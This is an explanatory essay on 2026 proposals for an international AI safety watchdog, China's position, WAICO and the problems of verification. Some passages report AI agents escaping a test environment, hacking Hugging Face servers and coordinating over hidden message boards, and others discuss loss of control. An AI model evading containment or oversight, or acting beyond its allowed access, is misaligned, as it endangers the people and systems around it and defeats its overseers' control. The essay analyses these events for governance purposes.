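# Would China Join an International AI Safety Watchdog, and What Would States Gain by Staying Out?

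## What would an international AI safety watchdog do, and who has proposed one?

An international AI safety watchdog would set safety standards for advanced AI and check whether states and companies follow them. No such body exists yet. In 2026, executives at OpenAI, the leaders of 20 countries and more than 400 scientists each proposed a version, and several of them cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, as a model. The proposals differ considerably on who would belong and what the body could do. Neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading AI companies are, has signed the only version that governments wrote.

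Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Training one takes electricity, data, scarce specialists and an enormous amount of compute, which is the computing work used to train or run a model, measured in operations. Few countries have all of these. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University in Sweden, a country without a frontier developer can adopt foreign systems and depend on the state that controls them, which may restrict the service or keep the best capabilities for itself. Or it can limit its use of foreign systems and risk falling behind economically and militarily. The article favors a third option, in which mid-sized economies pool their resources and build models together.

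The dependence was already visible in June 2026, when the Trump administration stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, according to SecurityWeek. Countries can partly avoid it by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. These models give advanced abilities to countries that could never have paid for the training, and no regulator can recall them once people have downloaded them.

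The calls for oversight followed a series of security failures. In July, experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models. The agents were part of a swarm of more than 1,200 that communicated over hidden message boards, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported hacking incidents involving their models. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for slower development. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (2026) describes this sequence of events.

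### Four different jobs

"Watchdog" can mean at least four jobs, and a body could do some of them without the others.

The easiest task for a watchdog is setting standards, which means writing down what a careful developer does. One example is the rule that a model able to hack computers should run only on machines with no outside network connection (an "air gap") until someone has shown that a looser arrangement is safe. A state gives up very little by agreeing to a standard, because it binds nobody until a government puts it into law or signs a treaty that contains it.

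A watchdog could also test models, ideally before their release, to measure what they can do, such as whether they can break into a network or escape their test environment. Several countries already have an AI safety institute, a national body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. Testing needs cooperation from the developer and the developer's government. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) reported that, until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American labs from giving the British institute early access to their models.

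Verification is harder. It means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. An evaluator who tests the model that a company hands over learns nothing about any model the company keeps back. A verifier has to find out whether somebody is training a bigger model than they declared, or running an approved one without the safeguards they promised. That probably requires some kind of access to data centres, chips and records, which companies guard as trade secrets and governments may guard as military ones. Rival states can't rely on testing and trust as friendly ones can, so any watchdog that includes both Washington and Beijing depends on verification more than on its other jobs.

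The last function is to convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability they have agreed in advance to consider dangerous. They might then only share information, or they might order a slowdown. This is still undecided, and a state would want to know before deciding whether to join.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The IAEA publishes safety standards for things like reactors and waste, but these are mostly advice, and national regulators decide what to enforce. On weapons, it has real powers of inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and signs a "safeguards" agreement with the agency. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by weighing and measuring the material, installing seals and cameras where it is stored, and taking swabs that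 can pick up traces of undeclared work. They look for discrepancies as large as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If inspectors can't reconcile the declaration with what they find, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

A trained AI model is a file that people can copy, so inspectors cannot track it as they track plutonium. The nearest physical equivalent is the hardware, since a frontier training run needs huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings with very large power supplies, which are hard to hide. But the same chips also run ordinary commercial services, so an inspector who finds them learns little about how they are being used. Governments also have not agreed on which abilities count as dangerous or how to measure them,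 so AI has no threshold comparable to the 8 kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards.

The most serious difference between the IAEA and an AI watchdog is whom the inspectors would visit. Full IAEA safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including China and the United States, open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI watchdog would have to inspect the leading AI states, because they have the most dangerous models. Chinese and American membership of the IAEA is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that either would accept such inspections, since it has never obliged them to let inspectors near the programmes that worry the other.

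### The proposals of 2026

In September 2025, supporters of a campaign for global "red lines" on AI, including the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called for an independent body to put those limits into practice (Euronews, 2025). AI companies began calling for one too in 2026.

On 13 May, hours before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that OpenAI would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) has the fullest account. Lehane said the body could resemble the IAEA, which he described as setting safety standards in order to prevent the spread of weapons. Setting safety standards and preventing the spread of weapons are separate IAEA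 jobs, and the mechanism he suggested fits only the first. He wanted to connect the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the safety institutes that other countries are creating. Such a network could share test methods and results, but it would have no inspectors. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

On 8 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went much further. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), they proposed an international organisation whose goals would include "slowing frontier development when needed" so that safety work and society's defences could keep up (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, 2026). Their reason was the prospect of AI systems doing AI research, which they expected to set the pace of progress within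 a few years. They wrote that by March 2028 such systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research. Anthropic had said much the same about the value of a slowdown a week earlier.

A little suspicion of this proposal is fair. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* (2026) covered it alongside the company's filing to sell shares to the public, and a firm gives up nothing by asking for a slowdown that only someone else can start. Still, the power to coordinate a slowdown is the strongest power in any of the five proposals, and it was suggested by a company that would itself have to slow down.

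Altman said at the G7 summit in France later that month that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails and that safety should not be left to technology companies. In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, he proposed that the forum be American-led and include government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would act as a governance mechanism over the labs and "guard against the commercial pressures that can ..." (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The new element was that those who took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology. This is an exclusion measure, meaning a benefit that members withhold from outsiders, such as trade, chips or access to models.

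He cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as precedents, and argued correctly that rival powers have managed to govern dangerous technologies together before. The IAEA's record in the Cold War can be seen as encouraging, because the agency kept working throughout, or as discouraging, because it did nothing to stop the Americans and the Soviets from building up their arsenals.

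Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for something narrower, an international standards body to help set protocols for new models. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed that idea, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Governments became involved when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Call) at the UN in New York on 21 September. A few days earlier, Støre had explained his reasoning in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), saying that if the heads of three arms manufacturers had announced that they were losing control of their products, the state would have stepped in. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported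 that he too compared the institution he wanted to the IAEA.

The text is short, and the Finnish presidency has published it in full as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
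3. UN member states should start from the bodies they already have and "explore creating" an international institution. Its work would be to set standards, to "enable verification" and to call governments together when a model passes a capability threshold.

The third request covers three of the four jobs, and the first assigns testing to independent evaluators. But states are only to "explore" the institution, and the institution is only to "enable" verification, which might mean sending inspectors or publishing a manual. Some of the press coverage made the proposal sound firmer. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (2026) described a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself, but the signatories promised neither. The Call also doesn't bind anyone, create an agency or name a threshold, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global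 oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. In the first request, the signatories ask companies for mandatory testing, which only a government can impose.

Newspapers have disagreed about how many countries signed. The launch list has 22 names, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa. The Finnish presidency's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the same total. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission in the version that the Dutch government released a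 day later. Either another country joined overnight or someone counted Finland's two signatures as two countries. The list remains open to other leaders.

Stanciuc lists France among the countries absent from the launch, along with the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, has since promoted his own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed it by 10 November and promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French group CeSIA criticized it for lacking enforcement power. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

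None of the 20 signatories is home to a developer comparable to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their support can still be sincere. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, quoted in The Straits Times, gave a good reason for signing when he said that the risks cross borders and so the safeguards must too. But the rules would mostly burden countries that haven't signed, so a long list of signatures is little evidence of whether those countries would join.

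WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and pointed to a new brief on the loss of human control from the UN's scientific panel on AI. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told reporters that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the US could restrain the leading firms now by enforcing existing European law and anti-hacking laws, and by making developers liable.

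His point about time is fair. The IAEA was 13 years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and Altman and Pachocki were talking about 2028. But his alternative leaves a gap. American and European courts can punish an American company, but they can't tell the US government what is running in a Chinese data centre, or reassure the Chinese government about an American one.

The scientists' letter of 13 October is the most concrete of the five. dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter covers only models that can carry out cyberattacks. The signatories want developers to air-gap these models by default, starting immediately. An international body would then work out standard methods of containment and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend) good enough to allow a model some internet access.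 Developers would have to tell this body about every security incident involving a containment failure. The body would keep a register of these incidents and eventually make it public.

The signatories acknowledged a weakness in their case, calling some of the summer's breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. His objection weakens the more apocalyptic arguments for a watchdog, but it weakens this letter less, because containment standards and an incident register are meant to fix careless engineering. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days before the letter that the bloc's AI Act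 was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

| Proposal | Who belongs | Powers | Verification | UN body? | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, 13 May | US leads; China and others may join | Safety standards, through linked AI safety institutes | None described | No, US-led | Nothing stated |
| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June | The leading AI efforts | Coordinated action, including a slowdown | None reported | Not reported | Nothing reported |
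| Altman, 1 July | US leads; governments, technical experts and others | Governance over the labs | None reported | No, US-led | Access to technology |
| The Call, 21 September | UN member states | Standards; meetings when a model crosses a threshold | "Enable verification", method left open | Through UN member states | Nothing; expertise for all regions |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | Set up in consultation with governments and experts | Containment standards; public incident register | Compulsory incident reports | Not specified | Nothing stated |

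The verification column is nearly empty. The scientists come closest to filling it, but they rely on companies to report their own failures. In the last column, Altman would reserve the technology for those who follow the rules, while the Call seeks expertise and trusted evaluation for every region, without conditions. Altman's design gives states a reason to join, but it puts the United States in charge of the reward, which China would find hard to accept. The Call's design is easier for everyone to accept, but it gives a reluctant power no particular reason to join.

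### Two questions about joining

Everything above assumes that states will join. A *member* is a state bound by the watchdog's rules, and an *outsider* is a state that has not joined. The first question is whether China would become a member, and whether it would accept inspection as well as a say in the watchdog's decisions. China has its own project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026. It has also agreed with the United States on an incident channel, through which each government tells the other about serious AI incidents. Either could be a step towards a watchdog or a substitute for one. It is also uncertain whether the United States would join and accept inspection, and a body that included only one of the two countries would leave out a large part of frontier AI development.

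The second question is how a state outside the watchdog affects the rules for its members. If members test every model for months before release and slow down when a threshold is crossed, an outsider can use that time to catch up. It also shares in the added safety, because preventing a rogue system protects every country. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without exercising any yourself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis both described the problem in 2026, saying that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone, Semafor reported. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes Guterres giving governments the same warning about a "race to the bottom on AI safety".

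Treaty-makers have tools for persuading states to join. An exclusion measure like Altman's makes staying out less attractive. A participation threshold makes joining less risky, because the agreement binds no one until certain named states, or a set number of states, have joined, so no state has to go first. Whether either tool would work for AI depends on how much a state gains by staying out and whether the members control anything it cannot get elsewhere.

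## What has China said about such a body, and what has it signed?

Since October 2023, China has officially supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. That is close to what the Call asks for, and it goes further than anything the Trump administration has endorsed. But China did not sign the Call. It has not agreed to let foreign inspectors in in any of its main statements on AI, and the summit declarations it has signed are not binding.

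### The official texts, 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), on its website two days later. China's Permanent Mission to the UN then sent it to the Secretary-General with a letter dated 23 October. That made it a UN document that other states can cite, but nobody voted on it and it creates no obligations.

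In the last sentence, the one that matters for a watchdog, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This commits China only to supporting discussions, and China didn't describe the institution's powers or say whom it would oversee. Two other passages come close to verification. China wants a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, and it wants developers to build AI that others can review, monitor and trace. It didn't say who would do the reviewing, and the wording would fit either a Chinese regulator or an international one.

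The Initiative also calls for decisions by consensus, a "gradual approach" and full respect for differences between countries' policies. These are ordinary diplomatic phrases, but if a watchdog could act only by consensus, the state under suspicion could block its own inspection.

The second main text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), came out of a conference in Shanghai that July. Its 13 points are all calls to "all parties" rather than promises by China. Under the tenth, on safety, governments should test AI for risks, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. The twelfth mentions "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", under which one country would presumably accept another's test results. Mutual recognition works only between states that trust each other's tests. The phrase is probably the most useful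 in the plan for anyone designing a watchdog, though it appears in a list of ways to help developing countries, next to joint laboratories and training courses.

The 2025 plan omits the 2023 sentence about an international institution. In its place, China backed a UN scientific panel that studies AI and a UN Global Dialogue where governments discuss it, neither of which has inspectors. Two months later, in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), Ma called the UN resolution on these mechanisms a significant step forward. China may have left the sentence out because it had begun to plan its own organisation, which became WAICO.

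Chinese leaders spoke more openly about the dangers of AI in 2026. Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June that the risks of "losing control of technology" were increasingly prominent, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for constant work on measures to prevent a loss of control, including technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

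The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes an action plan published in Shanghai that same day by China's main economic planning agency and other departments. The plan covers other matters, including supplying data, widening access to computing power and promoting open-source software. Two weeks later, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and organisations in New York. China Daily (2026) quoted him as saying that too much regulation would "stifle innovation", though he also warned against giving companies free rein.

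### September 2026

The most direct test of China's position came when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development over the weekend of 12 and 13 September. On Monday 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance, according to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. He was clearly also responding to an argument by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security, which any Chinese spokesperson would probably have challenged.

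Guo was milder on the Tuesday, when a reporter asked about the same appeals. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said the speed of AI's development made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He also mentioned domestic safety guidance that Chinese authorities had released the day before, and repeated that China supports the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance.

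In these accounts, Guo neither accepted nor ruled out a slowdown on either day, so headlines about China rejecting a pause slightly overstate what its foreign ministry said. The outright rejections came later, from advisers and academics.

Eight days later, the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI, where several speakers proposed parts of a watchdog. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and Amodei proposed systems for evaluation and verification. Xinhua reported these proposals in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), so Chinese state media did not hide the idea of verification from readers, at least in English.

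Fu Cong spoke for China, and Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) gives the fullest Chinese account of his speech. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against the risks of AI, and for a global governance framework with broad consensus "at an early date". He asked states to be careful with military AI and to leave the final decision to humans. He also spent a good part of the speech on access to technology, saying that every country has the right to choose its own AI products and that exclusive "small circles" slow progress and split technical standards.

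The English version in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* is sharper. In it, he accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their lead. He also told technology giants to accept "regulation by law and oversight by the public". This means oversight by national law and the public, and neither account reports him mentioning international inspectors.

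Even so, Fu was more open to common rules than some other powers' delegates. The American delegate rejected global governance of AI outright. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

### Why the Call is a puzzle

Beijing does not appear to have answered the Call directly. Xinhua's account of Fu's remarks two days after the launch does not mention the Call. El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* pointed out that the organisers published no explanation for the absence of China or the United States.

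The absence is odd because so much of the Call's text matches China's own language. Its signatories want AI to stay under human control, as Xi does. They want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, a constant Chinese theme. They ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution, and China had supported discussing one three years earlier. The dispute over pace can't explain much of the absence either, since the signatories don't ask outright for a slowdown, as The Straits Times noted.

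Unlike the Chinese texts, the Call includes verification, thresholds that trigger meetings, and mandatory testing before a model's release. China may have objected to any of these. It may also have disliked joining a text that Norway and Finland had launched, or wanted to keep its options open before Xi met Donald Trump in Washington three days later. No public evidence shows which of these reasons mattered, and China could still sign.

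### What China has signed

The military texts in the table come from a series of summits, started by the Netherlands and South Korea in 2023, on the responsible use of AI in war.

| Text | What China did | Legally binding? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed the call to action | No | US endorsed it |
| Bletchley Declaration, UK, November 2023 | Signed | No | US signed |
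| Seoul Statement, May 2024 | Attended the summit, did not join the statement | No | US joined |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed; the state was not a party | No, voluntary | OpenAI and Anthropic signed |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse the "blueprint for action" | No | US endorsed it |
| Paris AI summit declaration, February 2025 | Signed | No | US and UK declined |
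| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse the final text | No | US declined too |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | No | US endorsed it |
| The Call, September 2026 | Not a signatory at launch | No | US not a signatory |
| Paris Call for AI Safety, November 2026 | Not among the first signatories | No | US not among them |

China tends to sign the broad texts and stay out of the more practical ones. At Bletchley it agreed that many AI risks are international and that countries should cooperate on them. It also signed the 2025 Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which had 61 signatories, according to *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025). No government could prove that another had broken either text.

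China followed the same pattern at the military AI summits, endorsing the general appeal in 2023 but not the more practical blueprint of 2024. Its delegates still discuss the subject at the UN, where in June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, described military AI as an irreversible trend that matters for everyone's security, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). China made its most specific promise on military AI in November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden said in a joint statement that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of checking compliance.

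China did not sign the Seoul Statement, but this does not clearly show that it was unwilling to cooperate. The Bletchley signatories had promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. The Seoul Statement then committed a smaller group to building a network of AI safety institutes, which had ten members, not including China, when it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports three guesses about why China was absent. Chinese bureaucracy may have been too slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and not being invited.

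A few months later, China presented an equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its website described it as representing China in dialogue with institutes abroad. China seems to have wanted to take part in that dialogue rather than avoid it.

The most recent initiative, the Paris Call of November 2026, had six government signatories at the start: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement had no timetable and no sanctions. China was not among the first signatories and lost nothing by staying out, though it would have given up very little by signing.

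The founding convention of WAICO, which is not in the table, is a treaty that representatives of 29 countries signed in July 2026. Fu described the organisation's work as training, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and AI applications, a list that doesn't include checking AI models.

### China's conditions

Almost every Chinese statement since 2023 includes the same conditions. Some of these conditions would rule out particular designs for a watchdog, but fewer rule out inspection than one might expect.

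China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Every state has a seat there, and most are developing countries, whose support China seeks. That preference rules out the American-led body that OpenAI's Chris Lehane and Altman proposed. Working through the UN would also give China considerable protection. If an AI watchdog reported violations to the Security Council, as the IAEA can, China and the United States could each veto any sanctions against themselves.

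China's demand for equal standing predates its current argument with American companies. In December 2024, Fu told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). In the 2023 Initiative, China claimed that all countries have equal rights to develop AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The phrase "social system" is incompatible with any scheme that sorts states into democracies and autocracies, but not with one that inspects Chinese and American laboratories on identical terms. A government that takes equality seriously should find such a watchdog easier to accept than the unequal rules of nuclear inspection.

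Sovereignty is the vaguest condition. In the 2023 text it mainly concerns suppliers, who should obey the laws of the countries where they sell AI and not use it to interfere in those countries' politics. By 2025 it had become a principle for governance in general. A state can cite sovereignty to refuse inspectors, but it also exercises sovereignty when it signs a treaty that lets them in, so we can infer little from the word alone about what China would do.

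China's opposition to what its officials see as technology denial is much more concrete. It objects to "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which in practice mainly means American limits on selling it advanced chips. This conflicts with the exclusion measures that Altman and others hope will persuade states to join. China might accept a benefit that went to every state that kept the rules, including China, because its stated complaint is about barriers based on ideology. But it probably wouldn't be satisfied if Washington could withdraw the benefit at any time.

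Finally, China gives "equal emphasis" to development and security. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, as DigiChina explains, so an official who uses it may be thinking of cyberattacks or national security rather than a model that escapes control. This condition also makes it hard to persuade China to accept a slowdown, because a watchdog that ordered one would temporarily put safety ahead of development, and China would have to decide whether "equal emphasis" allows that.

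### Who in China rejects a slowdown?

The clearest objections come from people who advise the government or run research institutes. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" at a Hong Kong University of Science and Technology forum reported on 3 December 2026. Gao argued that regulators shouldn't hold back progress over any single worry and should work on making AI trustworthy. The Free Press Journal, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, has the fullest account of the discussion.

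Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. His concern about vested interests is fair, since Altman and Amodei both run companies that sell AI. But market forces are an odd remedy, because Amodei and Demis Hassabis had complained that competition kept them from slowing down on their own.

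Both men supported some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their design or rewrite their own goals. This is close to the Call's idea of a capability threshold, but Gao's threshold would lead to restrictions and not only a meeting. Gong compared AI with civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules, and he wanted mandatory incident reporting. The scientists' October letter includes the same proposal.

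Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned of a problem with Gao's approach, which is that a developer might not be able to predict when its own model will overstep its limits. If so, a rule aimed only at dangerous systems could take effect after somebody has already built one. Panellists also agreed that the industry is already dealing with AI that helps build its own successors, which makes the timing more important.

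These people are informed, but they don't speak for the state. Gao comes closest because of his advisory post. Gong has explained official policy in state media. For example, he said in *From digital to embodied intelligence* (Lin and Chen, 2026) that China isn't seeking competition with any nation. His views on the vested interests of American executives may well be popular in Beijing, but they are his own.

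The heads of Chinese AI companies are mostly absent from this debate. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading developers, were due to brief the Security Council in September, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026). But Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting lists four invited speakers, Bengio and three American executives, and nobody from either firm. Their absence matters because these companies would have to open their models and records to any inspector.

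### Would China join, or is this only diplomacy?

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page collection of statements, makes the hopeful case that China would join a body it had helped to design. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. The collection includes Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, who warned at Davos in 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries would lead to an obvious danger that everyone ignores. It also includes Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, who said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

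MIRI chose these quotations because they are promising, so they are not evidence of how common such views are, and the strongest come from scholars. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned of human extinction and signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has talked about existential risk. MIRI presents Yi, Yao and Xue as leaders of China's own AI safety institute, but DigiChina found that the institute was a group of eight existing research bodies and saw no clear sign that it was a government office. Its leaders have better access to officials than most people do, but the government doesn't necessarily share their fears.

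Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has made a more careful version of the argument. Two of its leaders, Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, discussed its research in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which introduced the conversation by saying that Chinese officials and researchers know about the risks and that international coordination is therefore "quite possible". That inference is weak, because a government can be very afraid of losing control of AI and still prefer to deal with the problem itself, without letting foreigners into its data centres.

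Ng also said that "some influential voices", whom she didn't name, took the opposing view that China doesn't care about AI risks or is unlikely to do anything about them. That view is too strong, given what Xi and Li have said since. But a sceptic can accept that Chinese leaders are sincere and still point out that they have only promised to support, promote and discuss. They have never said what an institution could do to a member that broke its rules. And while Washington refuses any global body, China can praise the idea without giving anything up, because nobody is going to ask it to open a laboratory to inspectors.

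A third reading fits the record better than either of the other two. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a commentary in *The Straits Times*, argued that Beijing wants an equal say in setting global AI standards. That would explain why China signed at Bletchley and Paris, founded its own organisation, and did not sign texts that others had written without it. It doesn't tell us whether China would accept inspection, since a state can want a vote on the rules and also want nobody to check whether it follows them.

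Action that required China to spend money, give up secrecy or lose face would be better evidence than more speeches about losing control of AI or another signed declaration. Gong suggested one test when he said that China and the United States should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. If Beijing accepted such a list and then used the incident channel to report a serious failure at a Chinese company, sceptics would have to reconsider. A lack of progress would be weaker evidence, because either side could be responsible for the delay. The Free Press Journal described the channel's status as unclear, and the American treasury secretary and his Chinese counterpart did not appear to follow it up when both were expected at November's Apec summit in Shenzhen.

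Other tests don't depend on the United States. China could let evaluators from a country such as Singapore examine an unreleased Chinese model and publish what they found. It could turn "mutual recognition" into a pilot scheme with another safety institute. Or it could propose a verification clause in a UN text on AI that describes what an inspector may see. If other governments proposed that clause and China worked to remove it, after the United States had walked out, the case that China wants diplomacy without obligation would become very strong.

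## Is the organisation China founded in 2026 a substitute for a watchdog?

WAICO can't act as a watchdog as it stands. Its members founded it to spread AI technology and make systems compatible, and none of their published descriptions of it includes inspectors or any power over AI developers. It could still be a political substitute if China cited it as a reason not to join anything stricter, but Chinese officials don't appear to have done that.

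### From proposal to treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Xi Jinping repeated the proposal that autumn at a summit of Apec, the Asia-Pacific economic group. For a year no country announced that it would join, as Reuters noted in The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Then 29 countries, including China, signed on 16 July 2026. Chinese diplomats had presumably done most of the persuading in private.

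Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more countries signing on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The total had reached 38 by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). China's foreign ministry still gave that number on 9 November.

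Signing a treaty usually doesn't bind a state until its government or parliament approves the treaty. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. Russia's prime minister approved the agreement later that month, according to Vesti.ru (2026).

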